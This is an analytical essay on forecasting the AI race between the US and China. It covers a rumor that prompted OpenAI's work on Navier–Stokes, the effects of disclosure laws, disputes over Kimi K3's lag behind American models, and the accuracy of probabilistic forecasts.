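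### A rumor and 88 hours

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard a rumor on September 1, 2026, that a competitor had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. OpenAI promptly responded by setting a large system of AI agents to work on all the open problems. About 88 hours after the first agents started, they had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down.

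The rumor was partly wrong. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, not Navier–Stokes. OpenAI learned this only after it had finished and checked its own proof, when it contacted them to propose a joint announcement.

The two sides disagree about what else OpenAI knew. Buckmaster had put drafts into OpenAI's coding tool and asked whether the company had trained its model on them. In a statement quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), he says he got no answer about training. OpenAI says nobody looked at specific user data to solve the problem, but it can't rule out that anonymized data helped improve its models. Scientific American reported that the company denied all the allegations. Both sides agree that OpenAI began its effort after hearing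 about the other team's work.

This is good evidence that a leading company will change its plans within days because of what it thinks a competitor has done, but weaker evidence of a race in which companies sacrifice safety. OpenAI also wanted to test a new internal model that was doing unusually well, so it might have tried the problems anyway, and it says it kept its usual safeguards.

Other cases are harder to interpret. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it warned of the model's hacking ability, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing". A week later OpenAI expanded its program giving security experts access to its models. But the program had existed since February, and Ding concludes that public records can't show whether the warning changed OpenAI's plans.

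The models simplify such events in ways that affect their conclusions:

| Assumption | Real conduct | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| News about a rival is true | The rumor that reached OpenAI was partly wrong | A race can speed up without any breakthrough |
| There are two players | Several American and Chinese companies compete | A pause by one rival may not reassure a company that has four others |
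| A stop is permanent (*Racing to Ruin*) | Anthropic moved its next training run from November to January | Rivals may treat a pause as a short delay and not respond |
| Players agree on the danger | Companies' views of it differ widely | A company may take a careful rival for a reckless one, or the reverse |

### Reading announcements, leaks and silence

A developer may want to look weaker or stronger than it is, depending on how it expects rivals to react. In Ding's main case, a follower can still catch up and works harder when it learns of a rival's progress, so an advanced developer does best to keep quiet. If the lead looked too large to close, the same news would discourage the follower, and the developer would want to advertise or even exaggerate its progress. Forecasters can better judge how much to discount a boast if they first consider which reaction the company expects.

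Bluffing makes announcements less informative. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a rival has caught up. A rival that has caught up would announce it 90 percent of the time, and one that is still behind would falsely announce it 60 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so an announcement raises the probability to 39 percent. If people start to believe such announcements, more rivals that are behind will make them. Once 80 percent of those rivals do so, an announcement raises the probability only to about 33 percent. A test by independent evaluators is much harder to fake. If a rival that has caught up passes 90 percent of the time and one that is behind passes 10 percent of the time, a pass raises the probability from 30 to 79 percent.

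A genuine leak avoids some of this selection because the company didn't choose to release it. But people may distort it as they pass it on, as they did with the proof by Alpöge and Buckmaster. A forecaster can often take a rumor as a sign that something happened but doubt the details.

Ding's model also shows why a warning should count for more than silence. This example uses the numbers above and two from Ding's own illustration: 20 percent of laboratories find a dangerous ability, and 10 percent of those that don't are advanced. Before any news, a laboratory has a 20 percent chance of being advanced. A voluntary warning raises this to 40 percent, while silence lowers it only to 19.7 percent, because most laboratories have nothing to report and most of the rest keep quiet.

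To forecast what a rival will do next, an analyst also needs to estimate what the rival believes. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that Chinese officials think an American company has made a breakthrough. They would approve a crash program 60 percent of the time if they thought so, and 10 percent of the time if they didn't. The chance of a program is:

0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 10% = 25%

If a convincing leak raises the officials' estimate that a rival has made a breakthrough from 30 to 80 percent, the chance of a program doubles from 25 to 50 percent. This is true whether or not the breakthrough is real, so an analyst who knows that the leak is false should still raise the forecast, unless the officials are likely to learn the truth before they act.

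### Disclosure laws and monitoring

A law requiring every developer to publish its dangerous findings would improve forecasts, because developers could no longer choose which ones to reveal. In the example, a finding published under this law would imply a 60 percent chance that the laboratory was advanced, compared with 40 percent for a voluntary warning.

Compulsory publication could also make the race more dangerous. The 60 percent figure is above the rival's threshold of 40 percent, so the rival would speed up after every published finding. In Ding's example, speeding up adds 4 percentage points to the risk of an accident and better defenses remove 3, so each compulsory publication would raise the risk by 1 point. Ding recommends giving confidential records of all such findings to a public body or outside evaluator. Officials could then see what companies leave out of their public warnings,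 but outside forecasters would learn much less.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. In its model, several laboratories compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule on research would lengthen this to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. The laboratories would slow to the same pace without any rule if each immediately published everything it learned about improving AI.

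The difference is in what the laboratories publish. A rival who reads a safety warning learns that somebody may be ahead, but not how to catch up. In Gan's ideal case, rivals get the methods, so nobody can get ahead and there is little reason to hurry. Gan admits that real releases fall short because they come late and companies keep some research private. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario, not from measurements. The result is therefore a poor argument for partial openness, which could help followers catch up without removing anyone's reason to race.

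On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to safety controls and audits with no penalties and no limit on development speed. Under Gan's model, the audits could lower the risk somewhat, but each company would still gain as much as before from going faster.

Monitoring is most promising when competitors already want to slow down and mainly fear that others will cheat. Evaluators could confirm that each company is keeping to the agreed pace without publishing its methods or most dangerous findings. Their reports would also help forecasters, who find the speed of internal progress especially hard to estimate from released models.

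An American disclosure law could improve Chinese forecasts of American progress while leaving American forecasts of hidden Chinese progress about as uncertain as before. The Chinese government can read anything the law makes public, but the law can't force Chinese laboratories to publish. Giving both governments the same information about each other would require inspections or data exchanges that China also accepted.

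## How much precision the evidence supports

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Within days, published estimates of China's lag ranged from zero to more than six months. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said America's commanding lead "is gone". Secrecy explains little of this disagreement, because everyone was judging the same public model.

### What people claimed about Kimi K3

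Axios relied on votes collected by the website Arena, where Kimi K3 ranked first for front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). According to The Decoder, K3 had 1,679 points and Anthropic's Fable 5 had 1,631. If these points work like chess ratings, voters would prefer K3's page to Fable's about 57 percent of the time. Axios made a weaker claim in the article than in its headline, describing K3 as level with models that had defined the American frontier "just weeks ago", which still leaves the American frontier some weeks ahead.

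Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Fedasiuk wrote that a gap of six to eight months had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks".

scaling01 measured the backward lag on two indexes. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 scored between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which Anthropic had released 49 and 37 days earlier, so the lag was about 1.5 months. On Epoch's index, K3 scored between two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. scaling01 also projected that Moonshot and Z.ai would each match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in late December 2026, almost nine months after its announcement.

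In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz put the overall lag at "at least four" months, with a median guess of six.

UK AISI and CAISI tested only hacking. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code to measure how close each model could get to a working attack. K3 scored 32 percent. The leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never gained full control of its target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading models reached step 28.5.

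| Claim | Lag | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| The lead is gone | None | Votes on web pages and chatbot answers |
| "A matter of weeks" | Weeks | Frontier AI in general |
| Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months, backward | Mostly agent tasks and short coding problems |
| Epoch index | 4.4 to 5.3 months, backward | Many benchmarks, adjusted for difficulty |
| Mowshowitz's judgment | At least 4 months, median 6 | Overall ability, including practical use |
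| scaling01's projection | 8.6 to 8.8 months, forward | Time for Moonshot or Z.ai to match Mythos Preview |
| Joint hacking tests | Not given in months | Ability to attack software and networks |

Most of these claims are compatible. A backward lag of five months and a forward lag of nine can both be right because they answer different questions. A model can build the web pages people like best and still be poor at attacking a browser. K3 was similarly uneven in mathematics, solving about 39 percent of the hardest problems in Epoch's FrontierMath test, while some American models solved close to 90 percent.

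The claims about frontier AI as a whole do conflict. If the overall lag was at least four months, Fedasiuk's "matter of weeks" was wrong. Axios' headline conflicts with nearly every other claim, including Moonshot's own. The company said in its announcement that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance.

None of these figures measures what matters most to a company considering a delay. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* that such a company needs to know how large the gap would be if American developers slowed down. That depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American technology, for example by distilling American models or using smuggled chips.

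### What later releases showed

Epoch AI later gave K3 a score of 157.33, almost two points above scaling01's preliminary estimate. Interpolating between the same two OpenAI models now gives a backward lag of 4.9 months. Epoch's 90 percent range for the score runs from 154.74 to 159.70, which corresponds to lags of about 7.3 and 3.8 months. Seven American models that came out before K3 have higher central scores, although Opus 4.8 is ahead by only 0.4 points, well within the margin of error. The range of lags fits Mowshowitz's median of six months but not a lag of "weeks".

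K3 also fell on Artificial Analysis, the index on which it had looked strongest. It ranked third in July but ninth by mid-September, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Rank is a poor measure of how far apart models are, since one company can push a rival down several places by releasing several models. But the fall suggests that Axios judged the race when China looked closest.

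In October, China Daily quoted Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University putting the gap at two to three months. In November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai had not released its next flagship, GLM-5.5, on schedule. One source in the article blamed the delay partly on better American safeguards against distillation.

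scaling01's forward projections are still open. The central date for Moonshot was December 23, 2026, with a 90 percent range from November 7 to February 22, 2027. People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that its usual six months between major releases could become a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad. K3's successor would then arrive in July 2027 or later, well outside the range. The US rule that threatens this access took effect on November 19, four months after scaling01 fitted the trend line.

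### What a "serious possibility" means

"Caught up" is hard to check because readers can take it to mean different things. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's Office of National Estimates, described the same problem in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951, an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what the phrase meant, Kent said he had in mind odds of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

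Kent proposed giving such words fixed meanings, so that "probable" would mean about 75 percent, give or take 12. American intelligence agencies now use a similar scale, on which "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 percent and "unlikely" means 20 to 45. This prevents the worst misunderstandings, but it still gives different estimates the same label. If one analyst put the chance of a secret Chinese lead at 6 percent and another put it at 19 percent, both would write "very unlikely". Yet a precaution worth taking only above 10 percent would be justified by the second estimate and not by the first.

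*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), by Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues, tested whether precise probabilities are more accurate than rounded ones, using 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world politics. The researchers rounded the forecasts into groups that matched common verbal expressions, including those that intelligence analysts are supposed to use, and scored them again. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. The result held for questions with both short and long time horizons and did not depend on extreme probabilities. So when forecasters distinguished between, say, 60 and 75 percent, they were doing more than guessing.

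The Brier score shows how much a given error matters. If the true probability of an event is p and a forecaster states q, the expected score is:

p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first term is the uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong number. Suppose the chance that China will lead on some index by a certain date is really 20 percent:

| Stated probability | Penalty |
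|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0025 |
| 0% ("impossible") | 0.04 |
| 50% ("nobody can know") | 0.09 |
| 100% ("certain") | 0.64 |

The penalty grows with the square of the error, so being five points off adds very little to it. Such an error would also be hard to detect, because a forecaster would need about 250 resolved questions of this kind to show convincingly that the right figure was 20 percent and not 25. Nobody has such a record on rivals' AI programs. A forecaster should therefore try hard to tell 5 percent from 20 and 20 from 50, but shouldn't spend long deciding between 20 and 22.

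### How accurate expert forecasts have been

The best-known evidence against expert forecasts is *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), for which the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. On average, their estimates were little better than giving every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple formulas that extended recent trends. About 15 percent of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of the events they called certain did not. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many.

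Forecasters did better in later tournaments. From 2011, a research agency of the US intelligence community paid teams to forecast world events, and a team led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won. About an hour of training improved its volunteers' accuracy by roughly 10 percent. The top 2 percent, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, mostly stayed ahead in later years. But most of the questions were precisely worded and resolved within about a year.

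Longer-range forecasts are less reliable. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* quotes Tetlock's conclusion that the accuracy of the experts in the first study "declined toward chance five years out". It also cites a later study of slow-changing features of world politics, in which experts looking 25 years ahead got a Brier score of 0.07, where 0 is perfect. But if only 7 percent of such features changed, a forecaster who always said "no change" would get the same score.

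Professional analysts can also be underconfident. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014). The analysts were good at separating events that would happen from those that wouldn't, and their main fault was giving probabilities too close to 50%. This underconfidence was greater for harder questions and for those that mattered more to policy.

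The Canadian results are compatible with Tetlock's because the two groups worked under different conditions. The Canadian analysts wrote about subjects they followed every day, chose which predictions to include in their reports, and had to answer to colleagues and officials for mistakes. Many of Tetlock's experts had to answer questions anonymously and outside their specialty. A forecast about a hidden AI program shares features with both settings. The forecasters may know the subject well, but the horizon is often long and the outcome may stay secret. There is therefore no good reason to assume that such forecasts will be too confident or too timid.

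### Forecasts of AI progress

An early test of AI forecasts came from Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions of events. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. About 70 percent of the forecasts were better than treating every value in the range as equally likely, but the average score was well below the site's usual standard.

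Forecasters underestimated how fast models would improve on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and of research papers, so the forecasts taken together leaned toward neither fast nor slow progress. Someone who judges a rival by its test scores might therefore need to correct their forecast in the opposite direction from someone who counts its chips. But Prieto warns against reading much into the compute questions, because some were about supercomputers that have little to do with AI.

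By 2025, forecasters had clearly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI specialists about several milestones, and it checked their answers three years later. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across this question and three benchmark questions, the superforecasters gave an average probability of just under 10 percent to the outcomes that occurred, and the specialists gave about 25 percent.

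Other forecasters have overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, described very rapid progress toward superhuman AI. In early 2026, its developers graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. The direction of the error seems to depend on who is forecasting and what they measure, so forecasters can't correct it by always predicting faster progress.

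Forecasts of Kimi K3's score in 2026 were a small test of how precise such estimates can be. Before Epoch scored the model, scaling01 guessed that it would get 156 to 157, another commentator guessed 157 to 158, and scaling01's followers guessed 158 to 159. It scored 157.33, so all three guesses were within two points, or less than two months of American progress. The forecast was easy because the model was already public and other test results were available, but it shows that people who follow the field closely can estimate a rival's public position quite well.

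AI systems may soon improve on human forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the best of them close to professional human forecasters, mostly on questions about world politics. It also roughly estimates that if a prediction market gives an event a 50 percent chance and the event does happen, a far better forecaster would have given it a probability 4 to 12 percentage points higher on average. This estimate rests on loose analogies, including one with chess, but it suggests that better forecasters could improve an estimate of a rival's progress and would rarely turn an even chance into a certainty.

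### Where overconfidence comes from

The K3 dispute shows that people can become too sure by treating a single index as a measure of everything. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks and none tested hacking or very long documents.

An index can mislead in this way even if every test on it is sound. For most models, programming skill predicts hacking skill well, because the two require similar abilities. K3 may be an exception. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained it partly on Claude's answers, which would have included little about hacking because Anthropic blocks such requests. Mowshowitz also mentions this explanation, as well as the possibility that open models are weaker at complex reasoning. Under either explanation, a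 forecaster who inferred K3's hacking ability from its coding scores would have overestimated it.

Trend lines can lead to a similar mistake. In the same article, scaling01 extended the trends on both indexes. On the Artificial Analysis index, Moonshot would overtake Anthropic in February 2027 and China would overtake the United States late that year, but on Epoch's index China would never catch up. Even within one index, the forecast depends on which developers are included. Epoch's trend line for Chinese models as a group reaches Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, but the separate lines for Moonshot and Z.ai reach it more than two months earlier. Those two were the fastest-improving Chinese developers at the time, and a forecaster who picks them after seeing their scores assumes that they will keep improving as quickly.

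Published error margins also cover only part of the uncertainty. The range for K3's score implied a lag of 3.8 to 7.3 months, a span of 3.5 months, but it doesn't account for models that either side is withholding. If American developers hold finished models back for up to 2.5 months longer than Chinese developers do, as in the earlier example based on Mythos Preview, the real lag could be anywhere from 3.8 to 9.8 months, a span of six months. If Moonshot had a better model in reserve, the lower end would also fall. More testing of K3 would not reduce the uncertainty about withheld models.

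Small samples add more uncertainty than readers may notice. K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The result shows that K3 can sometimes complete the attack, but reporting a success rate of "10 percent" would overstate how precisely the rate is known.

Many people who comment on a rival's progress also want something from their audience. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, used K3 to argue against regulation. Moonshot reportedly told investors after the launch that it planned to go public within six months. Mowshowitz lists ten earlier occasions since DeepSeek's R1 when people could have declared that China had caught up, and says that many people who make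 that claim want to stop AI regulation or promote open models. He also has a position of his own. He thinks America's lead allows for reasonable precautions, which is easier to argue if the lead is six months rather than six weeks.

Forecasters can use statements from interested speakers, but should give more weight to those that go against the speaker's interest. Moonshot's admission that K3 trailed two American models is one example. American companies have often attributed Chinese progress to distillation, so the comment by Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, that distillation couldn't explain K3's performance is another.

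Finally, a forecaster can stay overconfident for years if the question never gets an answer. Sempere reports that a colleague knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI", so two people could give the same probability and mean different things. Some questions resolve only after it is too late to use the answer. Rare events are also hard to score. Suppose a rival has a 2 percent chance each year of making a secret breakthrough. Until it happens, a forecaster who says 2 percent every year and one who says 0 will both look excellent, and the second will have the slightly better record. If the breakthrough comes in the fiftieth year, their average Brier scores (lower is better) will be 0.0196 and 0.0200, a tiny difference between a forecaster who took the danger seriously and one who ruled it out.

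### When "unknowable" is an excuse

Sometimes nobody can know how far a rival has got, and a range of probabilities can then be more honest than one number. But "nobody can know" is also a convenient answer for an analyst, because it can't be proved wrong.

Vague claims offer the same protection while sounding confident. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* recounts that, days before K3 came out, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Critics called this a failed prediction, but K3 did fall short of the best American models, so SemiAnalysis could reply that China had still not "truly" reached the frontier. Neither side could prove its case because the claim had no date and no test.

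The Canadian study suggests that vagueness makes forecasts less useful. Its analysts hedged most where their forecasts mattered most to policy, and so told officials less than they knew. Someone who answers "nobody can know" and treats the chance as even is still making a claim about the world, and often a bad one. In the table of penalties above, that person does worse than someone who wrongly says "impossible". The table assumes the true chance is 20 percent; if it were 40 percent, the even-chance answer would do better.

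Sempere's own, more serious objection to forecasting is that Bayes' rule works only if the forecaster has considered the true explanation, which may well not be the case in AI. Few people expected language models to become as important as they did. Sempere still thinks it would be a mistake to replace probabilities with scenarios, which can rest on even more assumptions about how events will unfold and may give no warning when all of them are wrong. A forecaster can allow for surprises by reserving some probability for "none of the above" and by naming the evidence that would show the assumptions had failed.

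An estimate can be useful without being precise. A lag of four to seven months is a wide range, but it rules out two kinds of claim that officials had heard, that China has caught up and that it is two years behind. Reporting the lag as 4.86 months would add nothing, because using a different index changes the estimate by more than three months. An estimate stops being useful when its range includes every answer that would change the decision.

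### Rewriting a headline as a forecast

At the Beijing summit in January 2026, a panel discussed the chances that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years. Justin Lin of Alibaba put them at "below 20 percent" and called even 20 percent "very optimistic", according to Liu in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*.

Lin's answer is much better than Axios' headline because it gives a number and a time frame, and because it went against the interest of a company that sells Chinese AI. But "below 20 percent" could mean 19 or 2. The period also matters. If the chance is the same every year and reaches 20 percent after five years, it is about 12.5 percent after three. Nobody defined "overtake", either. If scaling01's trend on the Artificial Analysis index continued, the overtaking Lin thought unlikely would happen within two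 years of the panel, but on Epoch's index it would never happen.

To improve on this, a forecaster can start by choosing a quantity with a history. One option is the backward lag on Epoch's index, counted from the first American model that scored at least as high as the best Chinese one. Epoch's scores give these lags at the end of each quarter:

| Date | Best Chinese model | First American model at that level | Lag in months |
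|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | o1 | 3.4 |
| June 2025 | DeepSeek R1 (May version) | o1 | 6.4 |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | o3 | 5.5 |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek V3.2 | o3 | 8.5 |
| March 2026 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | GPT-5 | 7.8 |
| June 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | GPT-5.2 Pro | 6.6 |

The average lag is 6.4 months. Using fixed dates avoids measuring the lag only right after a Chinese release. The counting rule slightly understates the lag, but it is simple enough for anyone to apply.

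If the next result varied as much as these six did, an 80 percent range for it would run from about 3.5 to 9 months. Z.ai's recent delay and the new limits on computing abroad justify moving that range up a little. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and its later scores show the same through mid-2026. Since China did not lead at the end of any of those 14 quarters, Laplace's rule gives a 1/16 chance, or about 6 percent, that it will lead at the end of the next one. This estimate is rough because a country that leads in one quarter usually leads in the next.

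As of early December 2026, "China just erased America's AI lead" could therefore become:

> On June 30, 2027, the best publicly released Chinese model will be 4 to 11 months behind the American public frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index (80 percent range, central estimate 7 months). A Chinese model has a 5 percent chance of having the highest score on that date. This forecast assumes that leading developers in both countries keep releasing models that Epoch can test.

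The forecast compares models within one edition of the index because Epoch revises its scores. In July, scaling01 put Fable 5 at 160, but Epoch's later figure was 162.48. Such revisions would have made a forecast that a Chinese model would "reach 160" easier or harder to meet, even if the models hadn't changed.

The range and the 5 percent are judgments, and another forecaster might reasonably choose 3 to 10 months or 8 percent. Because the quantity and date are fixed, the two can compare results in July 2027. They can also agree now on what should change their minds before then:

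| Evidence | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|
| Z.ai releases GLM-5.5 by February and it matches Fable 5 | Lower the central estimate to about 6 months |
| Moonshot has released no successor to K3 by the end of March | Raise it to 8 or 9 months |
| Washington suspends the November chip rule | Lower the top of the range |
| Anthropic and OpenAI stop releasing their best models | Expect a shorter public lag, and stop using it as a guide to the real one |
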